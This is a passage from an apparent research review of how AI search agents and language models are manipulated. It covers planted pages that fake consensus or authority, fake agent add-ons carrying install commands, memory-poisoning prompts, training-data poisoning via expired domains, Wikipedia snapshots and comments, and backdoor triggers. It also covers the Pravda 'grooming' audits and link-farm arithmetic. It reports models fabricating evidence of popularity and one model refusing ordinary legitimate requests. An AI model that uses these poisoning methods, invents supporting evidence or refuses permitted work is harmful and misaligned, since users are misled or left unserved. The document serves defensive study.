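Gemini-3-Flash treated each additional page as if it were new evidence. When Chen and colleagues planted one page from the synthetic consensus, the model's endorsement rate was 39%. It rose to 55% with two distinct pages and 77% with three. The rate also rose with each page of the citation chain, even though those pages openly depended on one another. *GEO-Flag* (2026) points out that one operator can publish a false claim on one site and cite it from another. The link works, so checking that citations lead to real pages won't reveal the problem.

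### Why repetition worked in one experiment and not another

In Chen and colleagues' tests, copying a page did not have the same effect as adding a new one. Gemini-3-Flash's endorsement rate hardly changed when it saw two or three copies of the same forged-authority page. In *Whose Facts Win?*, however, a second copy of one social media user's claim overturned the models' preference for government sources.

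The tasks were very different. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the model had to choose between two claims about a fictional person, building or other entity, without reasoning in writing first. A second copy of one claim turned an even split into a two-to-one majority. Gemini-3-Flash saw up to ten search results, so three copies were still a minority, and it could recommend real products it already knew.

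The measures also differed. *Whose Facts Win?* recorded changes in probability, which can reveal a small effect. For the test with repeated copies, Chen and colleagues reported only how often the model endorsed the product. Extra copies could have made an endorsement somewhat more likely without changing the final recommendation.

The distinct pages had different publishers and different text, so it is also unclear what made them effective. In *Whose Facts Win?*, attributing the identical second copy to another user barely changed the result, so a new name alone probably does little. Neither experiment gave a search agent identical text under several names, or reworded text under one name, which would separate the two effects.

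Obvious repetition can backfire. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that kept editing a business's web page to raise the business's position in Claude Sonnet 5's recommendations. When the attacker repeated one claimed rating across many navigation links, the business dropped out of the ranking. Removing the repeats put it in first place. The attacker guessed that the model had treated the repeats as spam, but the evidence comes from a single run. *ANTIDOTE* (2026), however, warns that repeated reviews can distort an agent's ranking even if they contain no new facts about the product.

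### Fake articles endorsing a false cure

The security company Lasso tested fake agreement on a claim that could harm people. According to *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026), the company's researchers built a website of gluten-free recipes containing one false medical claim, that colloidal silver can heal coeliac disease. They then supported the site with invented editorial articles that repeated the claim.

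Llama-4-Maverick promoted the false cure in 92% of runs, and in 98% when the researchers also presented it in a list article. GPT-4o-mini promoted it in 84% of runs that used the same combination. DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the manipulations, and Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted them.

In an interview for CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), Lasso researcher Eliya Saban says every model received the same retrieved material, including ten legitimate search results. The differences between models therefore came from how they used the evidence. Models also sometimes promoted the claim without citing the planted site, which left the user no way to trace it.

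Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance doesn't mean it can generally detect fake agreement, since it endorsed the invented product in 27.3% of SearchGEO's synthetic-consensus cases. A model's training data may include evidence that colloidal silver is a discredited treatment, but it can't include anything about a product that researchers have just invented.

These success rates also apply only when the planted pages reach the model. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reports that search agents gave the attacker's answer to about 80% of queries in controlled tests. The figure fell to nearly 25% when the collection contained more than 100,000 clean documents.

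### Real reviews with one false name

FORGE, Luo and Chen's test of invented brands, used planted pages that were much harder to recognise because everything in them except the brand name came from real web pages. With the top three pages altered, the 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases. They ranked it first in 57% of the answers that included it.

Four models appeared in both FORGE and SearchGEO, and their results differed sharply. The table gives success rates in percent when the attacker controlled the top three search results.

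| Model | SearchGEO, synthetic consensus | FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 51.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52.3 | 40.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.7 | 13.3 |

Claude may have done worse in FORGE because the pages showed fewer signs of manipulation. SearchGEO's pages existed to promote a product, and Claude noticed signs of coordination. FORGE's pages were ordinary reviews apart from the invented brand's name. When Luo and Chen replaced the reviews with wholly synthetic ones, 11 of the 12 models recommended the brand more often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it less often.

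This doesn't explain why Gemini-3-Flash improved so much. FORGE covered different subjects, including restaurants and clothes, and its models could not run further searches. Language probably matters less, because 8 of the 12 models scored within 10 points of their Chinese results in a smaller English version. A model's score on one of these tests is evidently a poor predictor of how it will handle a different kind of deception.

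Written reasoning made two models easier to fool. With it turned off, Qwen3.5-9B recommended the invented brand 18 points less often, and GLM-4.6V-Flash 9 points less often. But when open-weight models mentioned the brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they were fooled. Brief reasoning may draw a model's attention to the new name without leading it to check the evidence.

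Models also invented evidence of agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both recommended a nonexistent screen protector and cited signs of its popularity, such as frequent recommendations in technical communities, that appeared in none of the altered pages. Across the benchmark, answers in which the model was fooled contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases of this kind as answers in which it was not. A user could therefore see an apparent popular consensus even though the attacker had planted only a name.

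### Warnings and scaffolds

Chen and colleagues tried two changes to the agent. One was a defensive prompt that ranked types of evidence, asked for two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and warned that any web page might be adversarial. The other was to use OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (the software that gives a model instructions and tools). The table shows overall attack success rates in percent.

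| Model | Basic agent | Defensive prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The prompt helped all three models overall, but not against every manipulation. Gemini-3-Flash endorsed the product promoted by the citation chain 65.9% of the time without the prompt and 68.2% with it. Asking for two or three independent sources may not help much when the attacker supplies three that look independent.

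The OpenClaw scaffold more than doubled the success rate of forged authority on Gemini-3-Flash, from 27.3% to 59.1%, but halved it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Developers therefore can't assume that a scaffold that makes one model safer will do the same for another. The researchers didn't determine which part of the scaffold caused these effects.

In FORGE, Luo and Chen told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and give more weight to agreement between sources. This warning raised the rate at which models recommended the invented brand by an average of 10.5 points. The increase averaged 24 points for the six closed models and was 44 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Luo and Chen think the warning made models consider a name they would otherwise have ignored. The advice about agreement may also have favoured the invented brand, because the brand appeared in three of the ten pages.

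Filtering the answers removed most of the false brands, but also most of the legitimate recommendations. One filter accepted only brands that the model could have named without searching. It removed the invented brand in 95% of cases and discarded 68% of legitimate recommendations. Another required a brand to appear in at least four of the ten pages, which caught 90% of the fakes and discarded 63% of legitimate recommendations. An attacker who controlled a fourth page could have met that requirement.

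Luo and Chen also reordered the list to put edited publications first and pages that anyone can write last. This discarded no legitimate recommendations and lowered the rate for all six open-weight models tested, but only from 50.4% to 42.1% on average.

### Genuine software rejected and fake add-ons accepted

A model can avoid every invented product by rejecting anything unfamiliar, but users then miss genuine new products. Chen and colleagues tested for this problem with ten requests for OpenClaw skills, add-ons that let an agent do jobs such as booking travel or running payroll. An endorsement of a skill can include a command to install the attacker's software.

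With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten requests. In eight, it wrongly denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten appropriately. After the researchers planted three pages recommending a nonexistent skill, Claude refused all ten requests, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the fake skill every time and gave the exact install command.

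Claude's caution depended partly on what the software would do. The researchers changed four of the requests so that the skill only had to read information, for example by reporting flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude stopped denying that the software was genuine, but still gave no useful answer to three of the four. Claude made no wrongful rejections in a few clean tests of another agent system and of ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

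The GPT models' weakness was broader. Across 18 tests covering three agent systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fake skills and GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude accepted none. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed only two of 264 planted products. It may have done well there because it already knew established password managers and investment funds, but such knowledge helps less with add-ons for new software.

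### Earlier attacks and the incentive to join in

Some of these techniques began as advice for website owners. *GEO* tested nine ways of rewriting a page on a system in which GPT-3.5 answered from Google's top five results. Adding citations, quotations and statistics was especially effective. One measure of visibility was the page's share of the answer:

visibility = words in sentences citing the page / words in the answer

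A related measure gave more weight to sentences near the beginning. Neither measure depends on whether the added statistics are correct or whether the answer agrees with the page. This may be why citations helped in that study, although Wan and colleagues found that scientific references did not make a passage more convincing.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) published pages for fictional cameras and asked Bing Copilot to compare them with real ones. Manipulating a page raised its camera's recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for established brands. They had to direct Bing to their site because it ranked poorly, and most of their attacks used hidden commands. However, when models chose between plugins, wildly exaggerated claims could work without any command.

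They also found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by attacking but all of them lose if everyone attacks. When several of four competing products used the attack, a seller who didn't use it usually did worse than one who did. But when all four used it, each was recommended less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything after encountering several attacks.

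An attacker can also promote one site by planting text on an unrelated page. In tests, this led Bing to cite only the attacker's chosen news site up to 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successes, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the attack. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported their findings in March 2024, so these rates are for older products.

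### Planting trust in an assistant's memory

A planted page has to reach the agent again for each new question. Some companies have tried to get a lasting advantage by making assistants remember their sites as trustworthy. Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

A company can add a button to its web page that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a reliable source. If the assistant saves this to memory that persists between conversations, it may later treat the company's claim about itself as the user's own preference. A rule against obeying instructions found in web pages may not prevent this, because the prompt appears to come from the user.

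Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links sent by email. All 31 were real businesses, including health and finance firms and a security vendor. Free tools for creating the buttons advertise them as a way to increase citations in AI answers.

The planted trust could also benefit people other than the company. Many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust anything visitors post there.

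Microsoft's figures count attempts and don't show how often assistants saved the instruction or changed a later recommendation because of it. The company says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported cases in its own Copilot. Copilot users can view saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

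## Planting material in the training data

A planted page can influence a model without appearing in its search results. If a developer collects the page and trains the next model on it, that model may repeat the page's claims from memory. Planted text could change the model's answers about a topic such as diabetes, or how credible it judges a particular newspaper to be.

Planting material in training data is slower and less certain than planting a page for live search. A page planted for search can affect an agent's answers within hours, and its author can check by asking the agent. A post meant for training has no effect until a developer releases a new model, and its author can't easily find out whether the developer kept it in the training data.

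An attacker who plants text in training data gains persistence, because a company can block a site from its agent's search results more easily than it can remove one page's influence from a trained model. In several experiments, though, further training weakened what a model had learned from planted text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), therefore goes too far when it argues that the only fix is a full and very expensive retrain.

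Training can implant a claim more firmly than a prompt can. Slocum and colleagues compared models trained on documents supporting a false claim with models given the claim in a system prompt. Both kinds of model used the claim in related tasks. When a second model argued against the claim for four turns, the prompted models often gave it up, while the trained ones usually defended it. The trained beliefs were fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

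### Expired domains, Wikipedia edits and comments

An attacker first has to get the text into a dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this with near certainty. The first exploits image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the images. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used dataset, for $60. This attack can't alter copies that Common Crawl has already stored, because Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves.

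The other method exploits Wikipedia's snapshots, the periodic copies that developers download. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it is copied. The false version would remain in the snapshot after editors had corrected the live page.

Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a short code for each file, called a cryptographic hash, that reveals any later change. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted the idea. For Wikipedia, they suggested randomising the order in which articles are copied into the snapshot, or delaying the snapshot until moderators had checked recent edits.

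Most training text comes from neither source. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that an attacker could get text into a dataset by commenting on ordinary web pages. They inserted question-and-answer comments into stored copies of pages and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open dataset:

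P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would need to post only about 6,300 comments, assuming the sites didn't block automated posting. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, so they couldn't measure how many sites would block it.

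Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so it misses any text that scripts load. Planting material through advertisements failed because browsers load them with scripts. DFRLab found that the same limitation had protected datasets from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media. Common Crawl's copies of several Glassbridge pages contained no article text.

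### What 250 documents can do

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

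With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to write gibberish after a trigger and normal text without it. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

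The experiment can't show how many documents it would take to change a newspaper's reputation, because a backdoor is very different from a change in source trust. The backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so little competes with the 250 documents. A famous newspaper's name already appears in many documents, which the planted ones would have to outweigh. A model that trusted the newspaper more would also give its claims more weight on subjects the planted documents never mentioned, whereas the backdoored models only learned what to write after a trigger.

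Even for backdoors, 250 comments might not be enough, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged fewer than 40 words.

Graf and colleagues came closer to testing reputation. They trained small models on text that included repeated statements favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested whether each model gave new sentences favouring that company a higher probability than the same sentences with the names swapped. The table shows how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so. Instruction tuning is the post-training that teaches a model to answer requests.

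| Planted share of training text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, although the tuning data contained nothing about the companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, large commercial models should be harder to influence this way, but nobody has tested this on models that large.

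The smallest dose, 0.001% of the training data, still amounted to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens. An attacker could use the same method to praise a news site or disparage its rivals, since models store outlets' reputations much as they store other facts. But the experiment covered only companies and didn't test whether a model would then believe what the favoured company said.

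### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence training data is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, identified it in 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them; one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably publishing the articles for AI models, a tactic it named "LLM grooming".

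NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025) that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. It presented this as evidence that grooming worked. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported a rate of 5%.

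| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45, on 15 false claims | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8% |

The two teams found that chatbots linked to Pravda sites at similar rates, so much of their disagreement is about what the chatbots did with the claims. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. It also counted answers that repeated the claim with only a caution as misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation, but NewsGuard's published rules would class such an answer as a "debunk".

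The wording and timing of a test might affect its results. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of the ten chatbots repeated this false claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the answers cited a Pravda site, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. They ran their test in April, after NewsGuard had publicised the claim, so the chatbots may also have had better pages to find.

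In the Harvard study, only four of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda used the links to support a false claim. Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda, but Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

All 34 came from prompts about narrow or obscure claims, some of them taken from NewsGuard. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to data voids. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across a wider range of topics. They also argue that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish instead of targeting gaps. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them, so grooming and data voids are compatible explanations.

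Neither audit tested whether Pravda articles had influenced the models' training. NewsGuard refers to both "retrieved data" and training data, but its examples point to live search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published, and that is far too little time for a developer to train and release a new model. A claim learned in training might also appear in an answer without any link, so counting links would miss it.

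### What the 2026 audits found

Newer work supports the data-void explanation for obscure claims. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that attributed or questioned the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). GDI didn't compare these questions with ones about well-covered claims, so the audit doesn't establish how much the lack of coverage contributed to these high rates.

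*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Among Russian-language answers, 34.6% cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Openly Russian state media and institutions were cited far more often, mostly on well-documented topics, so data voids can't easily explain these citations. The answers were generally factual but seldom identified these sources as state-affiliated.

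The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the products retrieve pages. *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), the Estonian blog Propastop's article on the study, adds that Claude almost stopped citing two Russian state outlets shortly before the election. A change to its search or filtering could explain the sudden drop. The study didn't fully investigate whether propaganda had entered the models' training data.

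DFRLab found that Common Crawl, a web archive used for training data, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Developers don't necessarily train on every page in the archive. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model whose developers filtered out the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions.

To check what a model had learned, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the openings of articles and let it continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab couldn't test most Pravda articles because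 they appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

A model can also recite an article without believing it. It can learn how RT writes about Ukraine and still answer a direct question correctly. The amount of Pravda text per claim may be small, too. NewsGuard had counted 207 false claims on the network. Even if each of the 40,000 pages supported one of these claims, the average would be under 200 pages per claim. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The comparison is rough because those experiments used fine-tuning, and because other websites repeat many of the network's claims.

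The Pravda network's material could also spread through sites that developers are less likely to filter. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* identified 919 outside sites that linked to it within a year. Some of those pages may have linked to the network to debunk it.

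### Building a good record and then abusing it

Implicit meta-learning, in which a model learns more from a source that has been right before, would allow a slower attack. The attacker would first publish thousands of accurate statements under one name, on subjects where other pages confirm them, and then publish false claims under the same name on subjects that few other pages cover. A model trained on all of this might absorb the false claims more readily because the source's earlier statements were accurate.

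A source might be able to lie occasionally without losing much credibility, since a tag that was right 95% of the time still influenced the models that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested. That rate allows one false claim for every 19 true ones.

No published experiment has shown this attack outside artificial settings, and even in those settings the effect of a good record was small and depended on word order. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked a model for the person behind an alias, the source's record affected its answer only if the definition had put the person's name last. A false claim phrased another way might gain nothing from its source's record. The attacker would also have to put the source's name in the text, since most developers discard web addresses before training. Slocum and colleagues found that support from credible institutions didn't make false claims easier to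 implant, which suggests that the effect may be weak in realistic text.

An attacker could take over an existing reputation more quickly than build one. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals already buy expired domains to exploit the trust people still place in them. A model that learned during training to treat a newspaper as credible would not automatically learn that the paper had closed and someone else now owned its domain. The new owner could publish a false article there, and a search agent might find it the same week and judge it by the old paper's reputation.

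## What link spam taught about scoring trust

Search engines estimated which sites deserved trust long before search agents existed, and people soon learned to manipulate the estimates. The best-known method is PageRank, which Google's founders developed at Stanford University in the late 1990s. It treats each link as an endorsement and gives more weight to links from important pages. An agent that believes a claim because several pages repeat it is also counting endorsements, so it shares some of PageRank's weaknesses.

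### A score built from links

Imagine someone who reads the web at random. On each page, this reader follows one of the links with probability c, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the reader spends on it:

p(i) = c × [sum of p(j) / out(j) over all pages j that link to i] + (1 − c) / N

Here out(j) is the number of links on page j, N is the number of pages on the web, and c is the damping factor, usually 0.85. Each page splits its score equally among its links. If a page has eight times the average score and links to four others, it passes each of them 0.85 × 8 / 4 = 1.7 times the average. Every score depends on other scores, so the search engine starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until the ranking stops changing.

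*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) reports that people originally considered PageRank highly resistant to spam, because small local changes to the web's links have little effect on the scores. A link from a page that nobody links to carries very little weight. But the last term of the formula gives every page a minimum score of (1 − c) / N, including a page that a spammer has just created. A spammer with enough pages can concentrate those scores on one page.

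### How a link farm adds up

A link farm is a group of pages that one party creates to raise the rank of a target page. Suppose a spammer has k boosting pages that link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Let b be the score of each boosting page and t the target's score. Let L be the score arriving from outside the farm, meaning each outside page's score divided by its number of links, added up over the outside pages that link to the target. PageRank's formula then gives two equations:

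b = c × t / k + (1 − c) / N

t = c × (k × b + L) + (1 − c) / N

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

t = c² × t + (1 − c)(1 + ck) / N + cL

Moving the c² × t term to the left and dividing by 1 − c² gives the target's score:

t = [(1 − c)(1 + ck) / N + cL] / (1 − c²)

On a web of 1,000,000 pages, a farm with 1,000 boosting pages and no links from outside gives its target a score of (0.15 × 851 / 1,000,000) / 0.2775 = 0.00046. The average page scores 0.000001, so the target scores about 460 times the average.

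The farm's 1,001 pages together score exactly as much as 1,001 average pages, but the target holds 46% of that total, or about 460 times the average, while each boosting page scores only about half the average. Without its links back to the boosting pages, the target would score only 128 times the average, because none of the score it collected would return to it through them.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved that no other arrangement of a single farm gives its target a higher score. They also showed that spammers can gain by cooperating. If two farms of this size replace the links from their targets to their boosting pages with links between the two targets, each target's score rises from 460 to 851 times the average. But in an example where the targets of ten farms of different sizes formed a ring, the largest farm's target scored lower than it would have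 alone.

By the same formula, one link from a real site can help the target as much as 33 extra boosting pages, if the linking page has 100 times the average score and 20 outgoing links. Under ordinary PageRank, a spammer who can't get such a link can create the 33 pages instead.

Software often builds link farms in regular patterns, which a search engine can look for. But Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina warn that more sophisticated spammers use irregular structures, accepting a slightly lower score for the target page to avoid detection.

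### Trust that starts from checked sites

TrustRank, the method that Gyöngyi and colleagues proposed, removes the minimum score that makes link farms work. People first check a small set of sites by hand, called the seed set. The random reader from PageRank then jumps only to the good seeds, instead of to any page on the web:

trust(i) = c × [sum of trust(j) / out(j) over all pages j that link to i] + (1 − c) × d(i)

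If there are 100 good seeds, d(i) is 1/100 for each of them and 0 for every other page. Any other page can therefore get trust only through a chain of links that starts at a seed.

This relies on approximate isolation, meaning that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Because they sometimes do, trust has to weaken as it spreads. Each step multiplies it by c, so with c = 0.85, only about 61% is left after three steps, even if each page along the way has just one link. Trust also splits among a page's links, on the theory that someone who adds hundreds of links checks each one less carefully. If one seed has two links and another has three, a page they both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of a seed's trust, before multiplying by c.

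Under TrustRank, the boosting pages no longer have a minimum score to pass on. If L now stands for the trust arriving from outside, the target's score becomes:

t = cL / (1 − c²)

The formula no longer includes the number of boosting pages. If no trusted page links to the farm, L is 0 and the target scores 0, however many pages the farm has.

Comparing a page's scores with and without the random jumps can also reveal a farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call the following quantity relative spam mass:

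spam mass = (ordinary PageRank − PageRank with jumps only to known good pages) / ordinary PageRank

A page that gets most of its score from a link farm has a spam mass close to 1. This test flagged 25,000 of 31 million sites, and about 95% of the flagged sites were targets of very large link farms.

### The AltaVista experiment

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on every page that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into about 31 million sites and treated all the links from one site to another as a single link.

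To choose the seeds, the researchers ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites from which a reader can reach many others. Many of the top sites were still spam, made by copying the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites edited by volunteers, to look useful. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and dropped any that no major web directory listed, leaving about 7,900. They inspected the first 1,250 by hand and accepted only 178. A seed had to be free of spam and have an identifiable owner, such as a government body, university or company, because such sites were less likely to deteriorate.

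They tested the scores on a separate sample of sites. To choose it, they sorted all the sites by PageRank and cut the list into 20 groups with equal total PageRank, so the top group held 86 sites and the bottom group held 5 million. They drew 50 sites from each group and judged them by hand. Of the 748 sites they could use, 613 were good and 135 were spam.

TrustRank was most effective at the top of the ranking. Its first five groups contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the usable sites in PageRank's second group were spam. Ranking by TrustRank moved the spam sites in that group down by an average of seven groups, while good sites mostly kept their positions.

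Further down the ranking, the advantage shrank. Among sample sites in TrustRank's top ten groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. More than 13 million sites had no links from other sites, so they all scored zero and the method couldn't rank them. Some were presumably honest sites that nobody had noticed yet. The researchers considered this acceptable because such sites also ranked low under PageRank, but a new site with accurate information would still have been left at the bottom.

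The experiment has two other weaknesses. One of the researchers, who had watched professional spam hunters at work, judged all the sites because the team couldn't find an outside expert with the time. More importantly, the experiment counted a site as "good" if it didn't try to deceive search engines. A sincere site full of mistaken medical advice would have passed, so the results don't show that TrustRank favours accurate sites.

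### Why a score needs a starting point

A link farm is a kind of Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities to gain weight in a system that counts or links them. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no formula in a broad class can stop such attacks without someone choosing seeds.

Cheng and Friedman's theorem concerns reputation functions, which use the links in a network to score each member. A function is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links and not on who the members are, so two members who swapped places would also swap scores. PageRank is symmetric because it would give a hospital and a spammer the same score if they held the same position in the network. TrustRank is asymmetric because it gives the seeds special treatment. Cheng and Friedman showed that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, except for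 useless ones such as a function that gives everyone the same score.

To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a network has 100 sites, with a university ranked first and the attacker's site ranked 60th. The attacker creates 100 new sites and links them to one another in the same pattern as the originals, so every original site has a copy. No links connect the originals with the copies.

Swapping each original with its copy leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric function has to give each original the same score as its copy. The university's copy therefore scores as high as the university. The attacker owns that copy, so adding identities has moved the attacker from 60th place to a tie for first.

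Copying the whole web would be very expensive, and a search engine might notice, so the theorem doesn't show that every symmetric score is cheap to attack. But an attacker seldom needs to copy that much. In the link-farm example, 1,000 pages were enough. Defences can also make the ranking worse for honest sites. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* treats the contest between rankers and spammers as a game, with spam resistance and distortion as its two main features.

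The copying attack fails if trust must start from a fixed seed. The seed is an original, and no original links to a copy, so every copy scores zero. Even if the attacker gets a link from an original site, some asymmetric functions prevent the attacker from gaining more by adding identities. Cheng and Friedman describe such functions in terms of paths and flows through the network.

A path-based function might score each site by its shortest route from the seed, with 80% of the trust surviving each link. If the attacker's closest site is three links away, it scores 0.8³ = 0.51. None of the attacker's other sites can score higher, because every route to them must first reach one of the attacker's sites through a link from someone else's site, and links among the attacker's own sites only make the route longer.

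A flow-based function treats links as pipes with limited capacity and calculates how much trust could flow from the seed to a site. If other people's links to the attacker's sites have a total capacity of 5 units, none of those sites can receive more than 5 units, no matter how many sites the attacker has.

TrustRank doesn't fully meet this standard because it adds up every route, including loops. Trust that enters a link farm can pass to a boosting page and back many times, which multiplies the target's score by 1 / (1 − c²), or about 3.6. Adding one boosting page therefore helps a spammer, but adding 999 more doesn't raise the score any further.

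A seed alone is also not enough. A score that averaged TrustRank with ordinary PageRank would be asymmetric, but a link farm could still inflate the PageRank half. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues describe Cheng and Friedman's positive result as covering only certain asymmetric mechanisms, and propose stronger requirements for systems such as file-sharing networks.

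The theorem is about links, but the copying argument applies to any rule that counts agreeing sources regardless of who they are. A language model isn't strictly symmetric, because it has learned the reputations of many publishers. When it doesn't recognize the publishers, though, it must rely mostly on what the pages contain and how many of them agree. Gemini-3-Flash didn't recognize the publishers in SearchGEO, and each extra planted page made it more likely to endorse the invented product. If a model treats unfamiliar agreeing pages as separate votes, an attacker can gain influence by adding pages, as link farms did by exploiting PageRank's minimum score.

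### What Google measures from

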